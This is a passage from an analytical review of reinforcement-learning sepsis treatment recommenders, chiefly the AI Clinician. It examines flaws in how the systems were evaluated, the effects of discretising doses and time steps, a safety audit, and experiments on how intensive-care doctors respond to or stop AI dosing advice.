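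The designers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Doctors' doses matched the recommendations 58% of the time for vasopressors and 36% of the time for fluids. Most of the vasopressor matches were agreements to give none. Doctors gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the system recommended none 70% of the time, so they agreed on zero at least 53% of the time and on a nonzero dose at most 5% of the time.

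### Few patients behind the estimates

Importance sampling depends on patients whose treatment matched the new policy. The AI Clinician's designers therefore softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it gave the recommended combination 99% of the time and the other 24 combinations 1% of the time between them. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but if the other combinations share that 1% equally, a single disagreement cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, before allowing for how often doctors make each choice.

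*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, whose authors include three of the AI Clinician's designers, measured the effect on a similar system with 750 states and 25 combinations. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often did matched only 167 patients. The AI Clinician's test in other hospitals was about 20 times larger, so the same share would leave around 500 patients, but they would still be unusual patients with short stays. Over 3.7 steps, rewards are discounted less, so a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 6%, which would be unremarkable in a group that was healthier to begin with.

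Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to a sign of this problem in the original results. In most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues explained that the evaluation of this policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They denied that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That shows that the system isn't simply recommending no treatment, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its advice were as sick as the rest.

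The link between matching doses and low mortality is weak evidence too. The 2018 *Evaluating* paper plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended, and found the expected U shape, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. But random recommendations and a policy of never treating anyone produced similar curves, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the medians of the lower quantile bins are all close to zero on the chart's scale. The gap is therefore roughly the dose given, whatever the policy recommends, and sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another flaw in their own chart, which averaged the gaps over each patient's stay, so someone who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect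 match.

### Sicker patients and unstable advice

Even with plenty of matching patients, the records can mislead. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, give the example of very sick patients who receive fluids earlier than others and still die more often. Unless the data include everything that made the doctors treat them earlier, an algorithm may rate early fluids as harmful. The similar system in the *Evaluating* paper tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the system recommended an approach that doctors had hardly ever tried.

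Omitting a treatment from the list can also distort the advice. In another experiment from that paper, the system could decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only care it could choose. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared. The AI Clinician can recommend both of those, but not antibiotics or surgery to remove the source of an infection.

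Other design choices also affect the recommendations. When the researchers divided patients into 100 clusters and reran the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the first one on only 26% of treatments. Lu, Shahn and colleagues found similar instability in a neural-network system with the same five-by-five grid of doses. Depending on the random starting point, it recommended a vasopressor in 52% to 73% of one-hour steps, although the estimated values of these policies were similar. Doctors gave a vasopressor in 16% of steps. Leaving earlier treatments out of the patient's state made the system recommend one at every step. The AI Clinician's 48 variables include the treatments given, so this fault may not apply to it.

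Jeter and colleagues also objected that a reward based only on survival gives the system no incentive to correct dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what patients care about, and that treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term have sometimes made long-term survival worse. This is a reasonable defense, but a reward that arrives only at the end makes learning harder. In Lu, Shahn and colleagues' system, long-term rewards made the policies vary more from one run to the next.

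Some of the criticism was less fair. Jeter and colleagues tried to recreate the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended nothing. But they trained it on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and used one-hour steps. As Komorowski and colleagues replied, one patient's case in a different model is weak evidence about the original.

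### What four-hour steps hide

The AI Clinician also discretises time, into four-hour steps. Jeter and colleagues describe a case in which a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within one step. The average for that step may show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, so the system could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise between having enough data and capturing rapid changes.

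Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, tested the effect in simulation, where they could see how a policy actually performed. Their clinical test used 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal studies. A reasonably good program set the insulin rate and kept each setting for between 10 minutes and two hours. The researchers prepared three versions of its records. One kept the true timing of each decision, another treated every 10 minutes as a new decision, and the third averaged everything into two-hour or four-hour bins. They trained three kinds of learner on each version, 50 times each, and tested the results on virtual patients that were not in the training data.

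The two offline RL methods did best with the true timing, and clearly beat the program that had produced the records. Results were worse with ten-minute decisions, worse still with two-hour bins, and worst with four-hour bins. Averaging made the records show events that never happened. In one case, a rise in insulin that followed a meal appeared to come before it. Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect the drop in performance because it used the same averaged records. It predicted that policies trained on bins would score 1.5 to 3 times as well as the program they learned from, but they did no better or did worse.

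Keeping the true timing takes only a small change to the learning rule. If a decision lasts for a time Δt, the target for its Q-value becomes

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

where *r* is the discounted reward collected while the decision was in force. The learner can then handle a ten-minute decision and a two-hour one without pretending that they lasted equally long.

These results may not carry over fully to sepsis. Decisions in the simulator lasted 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour bin combined three or four of them. Intensive-care records also contain many more variables, which might make it possible to infer what happened within a bin. The simulator's insulin doses were continuous, whereas the AI Clinician chose among 25 dose combinations. Binning also did worst in the researchers' other test, which had discrete actions, but that test was a simple navigation game, very different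 from hospital care.

Evidence from real sepsis records is milder. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compares policies trained with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. Survival counted as 100 and death as 0, and doctors scored 94.1. On hourly test data, Sun and Tang's steadier method scored 95.8 with one-hour steps, 96.3 with two-hour steps and 93.3 with eight-hour steps. The four-hour policy scored 97.6, but that estimate was only about as informative as data from 26 patients. On four-hour test data, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps were best overall, though most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. If Frost and colleagues are right, estimates from binned records could also miss harm from binning.

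Shorter time steps leave fewer matching patients because there are more decisions to match. Using the same method, Sun and Tang got estimates that carried as much information as 306 to 341 patients with eight-hour steps, but only 26 to 50 with hourly steps.

### The 2022 safety audit

Several of the original designers later helped check the system for dangerous recommendations. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with clinical experts to define four hazards: too little and too much of each treatment. They then counted how often doctors had made each hazardous choice in 984,269 recorded decision points. That is about four times as many as four-hour steps would produce, which suggests that this version used one-hour steps. Its maximum-dose thresholds are also higher than those of the 2018 bins, so the audit doesn't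 cover exactly the same system.

| Hazard | Patients at risk | Decision points at risk | Hazardous choices by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid | Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of fluid already retained and high pressure in the central veins | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

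The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors for three of the four hazards. For the third, withholding fluid, the difference was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues give totals of 21,489 for the doctors and 20,079 for the system, a reduction of about 6%. (The doctors' figures in the table add up to 1,000 more, perhaps because some decisions met two definitions.)

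The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, a figure they found by trial and error. The number of hazardous choices fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total. The new policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably because this avoids leaving low blood pressure untreated. Its estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the doctors. Some of the drop from 99.5 to 90 is automatic, because only the new reward subtracts points for hazardous choices.

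Festor and colleagues conclude that they made the system safer without much loss of performance. The hazard count is better evidence for this than the estimated values. If survival and death still scored +100 and −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody dies and a value of 0 would mean that half the patients do, and neither is believable. The reduction in hazards was modest, since the retrained system still made 88 hazardous choices for every 100 by doctors. Some of those choices may not have been mistakes, because doctors may leave low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient, or deliberately raise blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages. The researchers did not test whether patients did worse after the choices labelled hazardous.

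The finite list made part of the audit easier. "No fluid" and "maximum vasopressor" are levels on the list, so a program can count how often a policy chooses them. The researchers could also compare how often the old and new policies used each of the 25 combinations. But they could have run the same tests on a continuous system, because checking whether a dose is above 0.65 doesn't require bins. The audit also looked only at the extremes, so a dangerous dose one level below the maximum would have passed.

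Deciding which patients were at risk was harder. Doctors don't agree on a threshold for low blood pressure, so the researchers repeated their comparisons over a range of thresholds. Pressure in the central veins is a poor guide to whether a patient needs fluid, but it was the best measure in the records. A shorter list of treatments would not have helped with either problem.

Blocking some options outright would have been a stronger safeguard than a penalty, which only discourages a choice. The designers could have removed "no vasopressor and no fluid" whenever a patient's blood pressure was below 55. Doctors would still have been free to choose it, since the system only advises them. A penalty may also not work as intended if the system assigns one treatment to a whole cluster, because the same cluster can contain patients on both sides of the threshold. A block would therefore have to check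 each patient's actual blood pressure after the system had made its recommendation.

### No trial on patients yet

In 2019 the designers wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device, and in 2022 Festor and colleagues described it as a proof of concept. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) used the model to study how clinicians react to its recommendations, but no published trial seems to have compared patients treated with and without its advice. Liu and colleagues' 2020 review found a similar lack of trials across intensive care, and in February 2026 Frost and colleagues still described prospective studies as scarce. Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2019 that learning from past records is most reliable for small refinements to what doctors already do. The AI Clinician's main recommendation, to use vasopressors nearly twice as often, is a much larger change.

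## How intensive-care doctors used sepsis recommendations

Trials on patients are lacking, but researchers have shown intensive-care doctors recommendations like the AI Clinician's and recorded how the doctors responded. These experiments show how doctors react to a recommended dose, when they refuse it, and whether several options lead to better choices than one. They can't test whether the advice saves lives, because the patients were simulated or came from old records.

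### Taking part of the advice

For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician using a newer edition of the hospital records behind the original. They showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians, most of them senior doctors. Each clinician decided how to treat four patients from hospital records while thinking aloud on a video call. The researchers chose moments when the system's recommendation differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients.

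The display changed with each patient, always in the same order. The first showed no recommendation. The second gave recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor in a sentence. The third added a chart of the measurements that most influenced how the system classified the patient. The fourth instead had a bar chart of five treatments, ranked by the system's scores and coloured by how often doctors had chosen each one. The researchers added this chart because the system often gave several treatments similar scores.

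The advice included exact doses, but for each of the two treatments the clinicians chose only whether to start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. Their choices matched the advice on both treatments about 42% of the time when they could see it and 33% of the time when they couldn't. This is weak evidence that the advice changed anything, because the clinicians made only 24 decisions without it, and two more matches among those would have made the rates about equal. For two of the four patients, the advice also matched the direction most senior doctors chose without it, so agreement in those cases is little evidence of influence.

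In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, three accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two accepted some part of it every time. The other 12 "negotiated", taking some parts of a recommendation and leaving others. Half of this group's 36 decisions with advice showed no sign of its influence. In 14, the clinician agreed with the advice about fluid or about vasopressors but not both. In others, the clinician accepted the treatment but changed the amount or the timing. One clinician had no objection to a small dose of norepinephrine, but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. A concordance score would count this as disagreement, even though the patient might be on the recommended drug before the four-hour step ended.

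The advice may also have moved clinicians away from the usual treatment without moving them all the way to the recommended one. Agreement with the senior doctors' majority choice fell from 63% without advice to 50% with it. But clinicians with advice fully matched the system's recommendation in only six of the 36 decisions where they departed from that majority. These numbers are too small to rule out chance.

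A larger experiment also found that recommendations partly influenced the exact doses doctors chose. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe any dose they liked for recorded patients. Seeing the AI Clinician's recommendation shifted their prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres of fluid per hour and 0.05 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute, compared with doctors who saw the same patients without it. Adding an explanation made no difference. Prescriptions varied more when the recommended dose was higher than doctors usually gave, and less when it was lower. The experiment didn't test whether the new doses were better, but it shows that doctors can move part of the way towards a recommended dose, so a system with 25 possible recommendations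 doesn't limit them to 25 possible responses.

### Doses that doctors would not order

The quantile bins caused problems in the think-aloud study. In the rebuilt system, the third of the five fluid levels was 75 millilitres over four hours. One clinician, who had never ordered so little, said, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her." Guidelines for septic patients with low blood pressure suggest about 30 millilitres per kilogram, or 2,100 millilitres for a 70-kilogram person, 28 times as much.

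Quantile bins suited the learning algorithm better than the doctors who had to read its output. Patients receive little fluid in most four-hour steps, so most levels describe small amounts, and the range where doctors have to make difficult choices gets only one level or a few. In the original AI Clinician, everything above 530 millilitres was a single level, which could mean a cautious 600 millilitres or an aggressive two litres.

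The four-hour step caused similar problems. Clinicians thought it reasonable for stable patients, but four of them would not commit to a riskier treatment for that long. They preferred to give some fluid and check the patient after an hour or two. Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The system couldn't recommend these checks because its 25 actions were all combinations of doses.

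One doctor who agreed with the general plan was glad to be given a specific amount because it left one less decision to make. This suggests that clinicians objected to implausible values rather than to numbers as such. Rounding would not have helped, since 75 is already a round number.

Some clinicians liked being able to compare outcomes on the chart of five ranked treatments, and one switched from vasopressors to fluid after seeing how few doctors had made the same choice. Others distrusted the information about what their colleagues had done. Clinicians rated cases 1.08 points harder on a seven-point scale with the chart than without AI. Tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could explain part of this difference, because the display without AI always came first and the chart always came last. Cases may also have seemed harder because clinicians considered them more carefully.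 The experiment had no correct answers to compare their decisions with, so it can't show whether the extra effort was worthwhile.

### Stopping dangerous advice

A person can act as a safeguard only if they notice when a recommendation is dangerous. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. The doctor examined the patient and prescribed exact rates of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed a recommendation in the same units, and the doctor could revise the prescription. Finally, the doctor could stop the recommendation, on the assumption that a machine would otherwise carry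 it out.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two that called for extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase vasopressors for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already had raised blood pressure.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who let the recommendation through and asked for senior help or a second opinion. This count is generous because doctors had asked for help in 40% of trials before they saw any recommendation, and they did so in 57% of trials after an unsafe one. They let through about 13 unsafe recommendations and asked for help with about seven of these, which is close to that 57% rate. A request for help therefore doesn't show that the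 doctor had noticed the danger, though a senior colleague might well have noticed it.

Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. One in three recommendations in the experiment was unsafe, but a system in ordinary use should do much better. If only 50 in every 1,000 were unsafe and doctors stopped recommendations at the same rates, they would stop about 42 unsafe ones and 276 safe ones. Nearly nine in ten of the stopped recommendations would then be safe. Some of those refusals might be reasonable, since doctors disagree about doses in sepsis, but they would still limit how much good the system could do.

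Refusing advice is also different from being unaffected by it. Doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the recommendation. Festor and colleagues measured its pull as

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

which is 0 for a doctor who ignores the advice and 1 for a doctor who adopts it fully. A doctor who starts at 0.1, sees a recommendation of 0.5 and settles on 0.2 has an influence of 0.25. This measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Unsafe advice was further from what doctors had planned, so the same fractional pull could move a dose further. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 on average after unsafe recommendations and by only 0.01 after safe ones. Fluid doses went the other way, shifting by 40 millilitres per hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice.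 The doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion, which offers some protection if a senior colleague is available.

Seniority made little difference to how often doctors stopped unsafe advice, but those with less than five years' experience asked for help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the others. In one unsafe trial per doctor, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. The nurse persuaded two doctors, both junior, to accept a recommendation they had at first stopped.

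Eye-tracking gives some idea of how doctors recognised bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 19 of 38 doctors whose tracking glasses worked. Doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe trials and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation. The screen also showed four explanations, such as the predicted change in mortality and the gap in Q-value between the recommended dose and the alternatives. Doctors did not look at these significantly more when the advice was unsafe, and they didn't return to the patient's chart or monitor more. The simplest reading is that they compared the recommended dose with what they already thought reasonable. But the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of the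 explanations, and each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or not, so they couldn't help doctors tell the two apart.

Doctors could tell from exact dose rates that a dose was far too high, without needing a short list of options. But the experiment had no group with discrete options, so it can't show whether a list would have helped them catch more errors or fewer. The errors were deliberately extreme, which probably made them easier to catch than a real system's errors. The doctors had no other patients to attend to and no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively.

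Intensive-care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output, rather than an exact rate, and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it. An advisory system could recommend such a target, discrete or continuous, instead of a dose. The nurse could still correct the dose between the doctor's visits.

### One recommendation, several options or a warning

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of presenting advice from the same model. The model reduces treatment to 12 options, which combine four choices for fluid balance (no fluid, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics, which remove fluid) with three for vasopressors (none, one, or more than one). These categories are closer to how doctors plan treatment than quantile bins are, but they are broad, so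 100 millilitres and 900 millilitres of fluid count as the same option.

The model finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate in hospital. It doesn't use reinforcement learning. With 12 treatments, each group averages about eight moments. On one sample screen, the model recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off vasopressors. Doctors often do this when patients are recovering, so a low death rate afterwards may not be due to the treatment. The model compares patients with similar severity scores, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

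When the researchers applied weighted importance sampling to 6,928 other patients, the model's recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' treatment. This advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and in those for whom the plausible treatments differed widely. Doctors most want help with these cases, according to the team's earlier interviews and think-aloud sessions, described in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026).

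The experiment therefore used six complex cases. The researchers randomly assigned 228 US critical-care physicians to one of three types of advice:

- **Recommended Treatment** showed the one treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death.
- **Options to Consider** showed two or three treatments with low estimated risk, always including the recommended one.
- **Options to Avoid** showed one to three treatments with the highest estimated risk.

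Each physician chose treatments for four to six cases, one of them without advice. Whatever the screen showed, the physician could choose any of 14 to 16 treatments. These included two to four conditional plans that the model could not recommend, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient doesn't respond.

To judge the choices, five specialists with 15 to 22 years of intensive-care experience rated every treatment for every case from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the model's advice. The researchers used the median rating, or one the specialists agreed on after discussion if their ratings were far apart. A choice was "optimal" if it had the highest rating for that case, and each case had one to four such treatments.

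| Advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The abstract compares the 56.3% with 42.9% for a "less prescriptive" type of advice, which is Options to Avoid rather than the list of good options. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. Physicians with a single recommendation also did better than those with Options to Consider and those without advice, but either difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and p = 0.077). The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for preferring one recommendation to a list of two or three.

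Physicians without advice made optimal choices 47.1% of the time, so most of the gap between 56.3% and 31.8% exists because they were better than the model at these cases. The advice added at most about nine percentage points.

The panel of specialists can recognise treatment that fits current expert opinion, but it might give a low rating to a system that discovered something better than current practice. Some of the doses classed as dangerous in the simulated ward could likewise have been improvements, although it seems unlikely that many were.

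### Correcting a near miss

To find out how physicians improved on poor advice, Sivaraman and colleagues located each choice on the treatment grid. They counted a plan as adjacent if it was one step away from a recommended plan in either fluids or vasopressors and the same in the other.

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. The increase was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good, which suggests that some physicians relied on it too much. They chose plans adjacent to the recommended one less often than they would have unaided when the advice was good (21.3% instead of 48.7%) and more often when it was poor (38.8% instead of 25.5%), though the latter increase was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal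 than plans further away.

One case involved a woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. She had already received a litre of fluid, and faint crackles in her lungs suggested that more might be risky. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a conditional plan 24 percentage points more often than those without advice, even though the model's list of options did not include one. The advice may have led them to a sensible plan that the model could not recommend.

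Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a recommendation the physicians disagreed with made them reassess the patient. Physicians in this group were more likely to report that the AI made them second-guess their plan. In written comments, though, only seven of 158 respondents mentioned thinking harder about the case, five of them in this group. Another possibility is that the model's mistaken recommendations in these cases happened to be close to good plans. Moving partway towards a recommendation helps when it is close to a good plan, but not when it points in the wrong direction. Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data.

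There was less sign of this correction with the other formats. With Options to Consider, physicians chose one of the listed plans in 38.5% of decisions, up from 15.6% without advice. Even when the list was poor, the share rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. With Options to Avoid, the share choosing good plans that the model wrongly listed fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Blocking bad options improved results in the wildfire game, but here the model's warnings were often wrong, and physicians already tended to avoid most of the treatments it listed.

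In their comments, some physicians who saw Options to Consider disliked getting conflicting plans with nothing to help them choose. "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence," one wrote. Twenty-three of those who saw Options to Avoid said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. Across all three groups, 12 physicians wanted more specific advice, which shows that broad categories have a drawback even when they are clinically sensible. Overall usability ratings did not differ significantly between the formats.

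### Acceptance is not a measure of quality

Evidence from general practice suggests that doctors are more likely to follow advice that offers several alternatives. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (2025), Altinger, Maher and colleagues gave 402 US physicians two cases, one about hip pain and one about back pain. Each physician could keep to the existing plan or choose a suggested alternative. They chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when offered one and 62% when offered two or more. In the back-pain case, where the existing plan was an opioid, offering three or four alternatives worked no better than offering two. An older, influential experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir had instead found that a second alternative made physicians more likely to keep to the existing plan.

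This is good evidence that a list can increase uptake, at least for decisions like these. But the alternatives were all similar anti-inflammatory drugs, and the researchers designed the cases to have no single right answer, so physicians could choose almost any item on the list without doing worse. In sepsis, two plausible options may be opposite treatments, such as giving fluid and removing it, and choosing the wrong one can do harm.

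Claim 3 is that people can understand and carry out a short list of options. The experiments suggest that the content of the options matters more than whether they are discrete. Clinicians understood "75 millilitres over four hours" well enough to see that it made little sense. Doctors in the simulated ward also understood exact rates well enough to stop most dangerous ones. A designer who wants usable options should start from the amounts, targets and conditional plans that doctors already use, then check whether the records can support them.

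The experiments give less support to the claim that choosing from a list leaves authority with the person (claim 4). Doctors who saw a single recommendation still rejected it, changed the dose, delayed it or accepted only half of it. They could do this without a list, as long as they were free to prescribe something that wasn't on the screen. The experiments were also short, and disagreeing with the system had no consequences. Doctors might behave differently if they had used the system for months, or if their hospital expected them to justify every departure from its recommendations.

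Concordance, the rate at which physicians pick a plan shown on the screen, would be a poor measure for choosing between formats. In the 2026 experiment, it was 38.5% with Options to Consider and 26.8% with Recommended Treatment, partly because Options to Consider listed more plans. A hospital that tracked only concordance would choose Options to Consider, although physicians who saw it made optimal choices no more often than they did without advice.

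## Vasopressors and ventilators: discrete and continuous settings compared on patient records

The AI Clinician used bins from the start, so research on it couldn't show whether continuous doses would have worked better. Two studies from 2025 made that comparison on intensive-care records and reached opposite conclusions. Zou and colleagues report that bins gave better norepinephrine recommendations than a continuous range. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues built a system that advises on ventilator settings and argue that bins can lead to settings unlike those doctors use.

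### Norepinephrine: continuous, binned or stepwise

Zou and colleagues' system manages two drugs for septic shock. At each step it sets the norepinephrine rate, up to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and decides whether to give vasopressin, which doctors add when norepinephrine isn't enough. The researchers trained one version that could pick any norepinephrine rate up to that limit. Others picked one of 3, 5 or 10 equal bins and gave its midpoint, or changed the current rate in steps of 0.05. Another ten-bin version had a memory of the previous few steps.

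The continuous version draws 50 random doses, estimates the Q-value of each and picks the best, so it also chooses from a finite list, though a longer one that changes every time. The binned versions give the neural network a separate input for each bin, which makes it easy to learn very different values for neighbouring doses, while the continuous version uses a single input for the dose. A difference in their results could come from how the dose is entered rather than from the bins themselves.

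| Norepinephrine doses | Doctors' average Q-value | System's average Q-value | Probability of improvement, minus 50% | Gain under importance sampling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 1.16 | 1.35 | 6.3% | 6.84 (−0.8 to 14.2) |
| 3 bins | 1.45 | 1.58 | 3.0% | 8.98 (2.6 to 15.3) |
| 5 bins | 2.12 | 2.38 | 4.4% | 27.79 (19.8 to 35.8) |
| 10 bins | 4.36 | 4.67 | 6.4% | 29.50 (20.1 to 38.3) |
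| 10 bins with memory | 0.47 | 0.87 | 17.4% | 43.40 (33.6 to 54.1) |
| Changes of up to 0.2 | 3.51 | 4.02 | 25.1% | – |

The last column is the main evidence for bins. Ten bins improved on the doctors by more than four times as much as continuous doses did, and the two intervals don't overlap. But ten bins also did better than five, and five did better than three, which suggests that precision helps. If so, continuous doses should have done at least as well as ten bins, so it is odd that they did worst of all.

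The "probability of improvement" column shows almost no difference between continuous doses and ten bins. Each figure is the share of a bell curve, fitted to the system's Q-values, that lies above the doctors' average. It isn't a probability of survival, although Zou and colleagues' conference abstract describes a gain of over 15% in "survival improvement probability".

### What the two scores measure

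Zou and colleagues call their first evaluation fitted Q-evaluation, a method that normally trains a separate model to judge a finished policy. According to the paper's appendix, however, their Q-values come from the trained system itself, and the averages match the system's own to within rounding. A system that always picks the action with the highest Q-value will almost never give the doctors' actions a higher value. The gains in these columns are therefore close to guaranteed, and the near tie between continuous doses and ten bins is weak evidence about which is better for patients.

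The doctors' own averages are another reason for caution, because they range from 0.47 to 4.36 even though the doctors, the patients and the reward are the same in every row. Some variation is legitimate, because each Q-value assumes that the system takes over after the doctor's next decision. But going from continuous doses to ten bins raises the doctors' score by 3.2, which is ten times the ten-bin system's gain of 0.31 over them. On a scale where survival is worth +10 and death −10, a rise of 3.2 is equivalent to roughly 16 extra survivors per 100 patients.

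The importance-sampling scores come from a separate round of training with a more detailed reward, which Zou and colleagues took from an earlier study called OVISS. A patient earns 1 point for every step alive, plus points for improvements such as falling lactate, and loses 20 points for dying. To evaluate a policy, the researchers weight each recorded step by

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{system}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

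where *a_t* is what the doctor did. The usual method multiplies these ratios over the whole stay. Zou and colleagues instead average them, first to get a weighted reward per step for each patient and then to decide how much each patient counts. This keeps a few patients from dominating the result, which helps explain the narrow intervals. But it only tests whether doctors' decisions earned more reward when they resembled the system's. It doesn't follow patients into the different states that a new policy would produce.

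With this formula, a policy's score equals its weighted reward per step multiplied by the weighted average length of stay. The published figures therefore make it possible to separate the two:

| | Reward per step | Implied average steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2.13 | 52.6 | 112.0 |
| Continuous | 2.23 | 53.3 | 118.9 |
| 10 bins | 2.40 | 59.0 | 141.5 |

About half of the ten-bin gain comes from the weighting, which favours patients with longer stays because they collect more points for being alive. A longer stay in intensive care is hardly a benefit in itself. If the average length had stayed at 52.6, the gains would have been about 14 for ten bins and 5 for continuous doses, a much smaller lead for ten bins.

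The weights also seem to fit continuous doses poorly. They should average about 1, but they averaged 0.77 for continuous doses, compared with 0.98 for ten bins. Without the correction for this, the continuous system scored 22 points below the doctors instead of 7 above. One possible reason for the low average is that calculating the ratio requires a probability for each recorded dose. The researchers used a softmax model, which assigns probabilities to a finite list, and they don't explain how they applied it to a continuous range.

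### How far the systems strayed from the doctors

The binned systems often disagreed with the doctors. The system picked the bin containing the doctor's norepinephrine dose 56.3% of the time with three bins, 26.4% with five and 13.3% with ten. Some of this drop is expected, because narrower bins are harder to match. Picking a bin at random would match 33%, 20% and 10% of the time, so the ten-bin system agreed with doctors only slightly more often than chance.

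Doctors gave vasopressin in 38.8% of steps. The continuous system recommended it in 77.8%, the five-bin system in 96.3% and the ten-bin system in 92.3%. These figures seem inconsistent with the paper's claim that its methods align with established clinical protocols, since guidelines treat vasopressin as a second-line drug. The figures come from systems trained on the simpler reward. The systems with high importance-sampling scores may behave differently, but the paper reports no agreement figures for them.

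The results also depended heavily on small changes in training. The version that could change the dose by up to 0.2 gave vasopressin in 97.3% of steps when it had no penalty for actions rare in the records. With a penalty of 0.0001, that share fell to 31.3%, and the average Q-value fell from 4.02 to 0.13. Zou and colleagues list a single random seed, and their intervals reflect only the choice of test patients, so it is unknown how much the ranking of continuous and binned doses would change from one training run to the next.

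### Comparing different lists fairly

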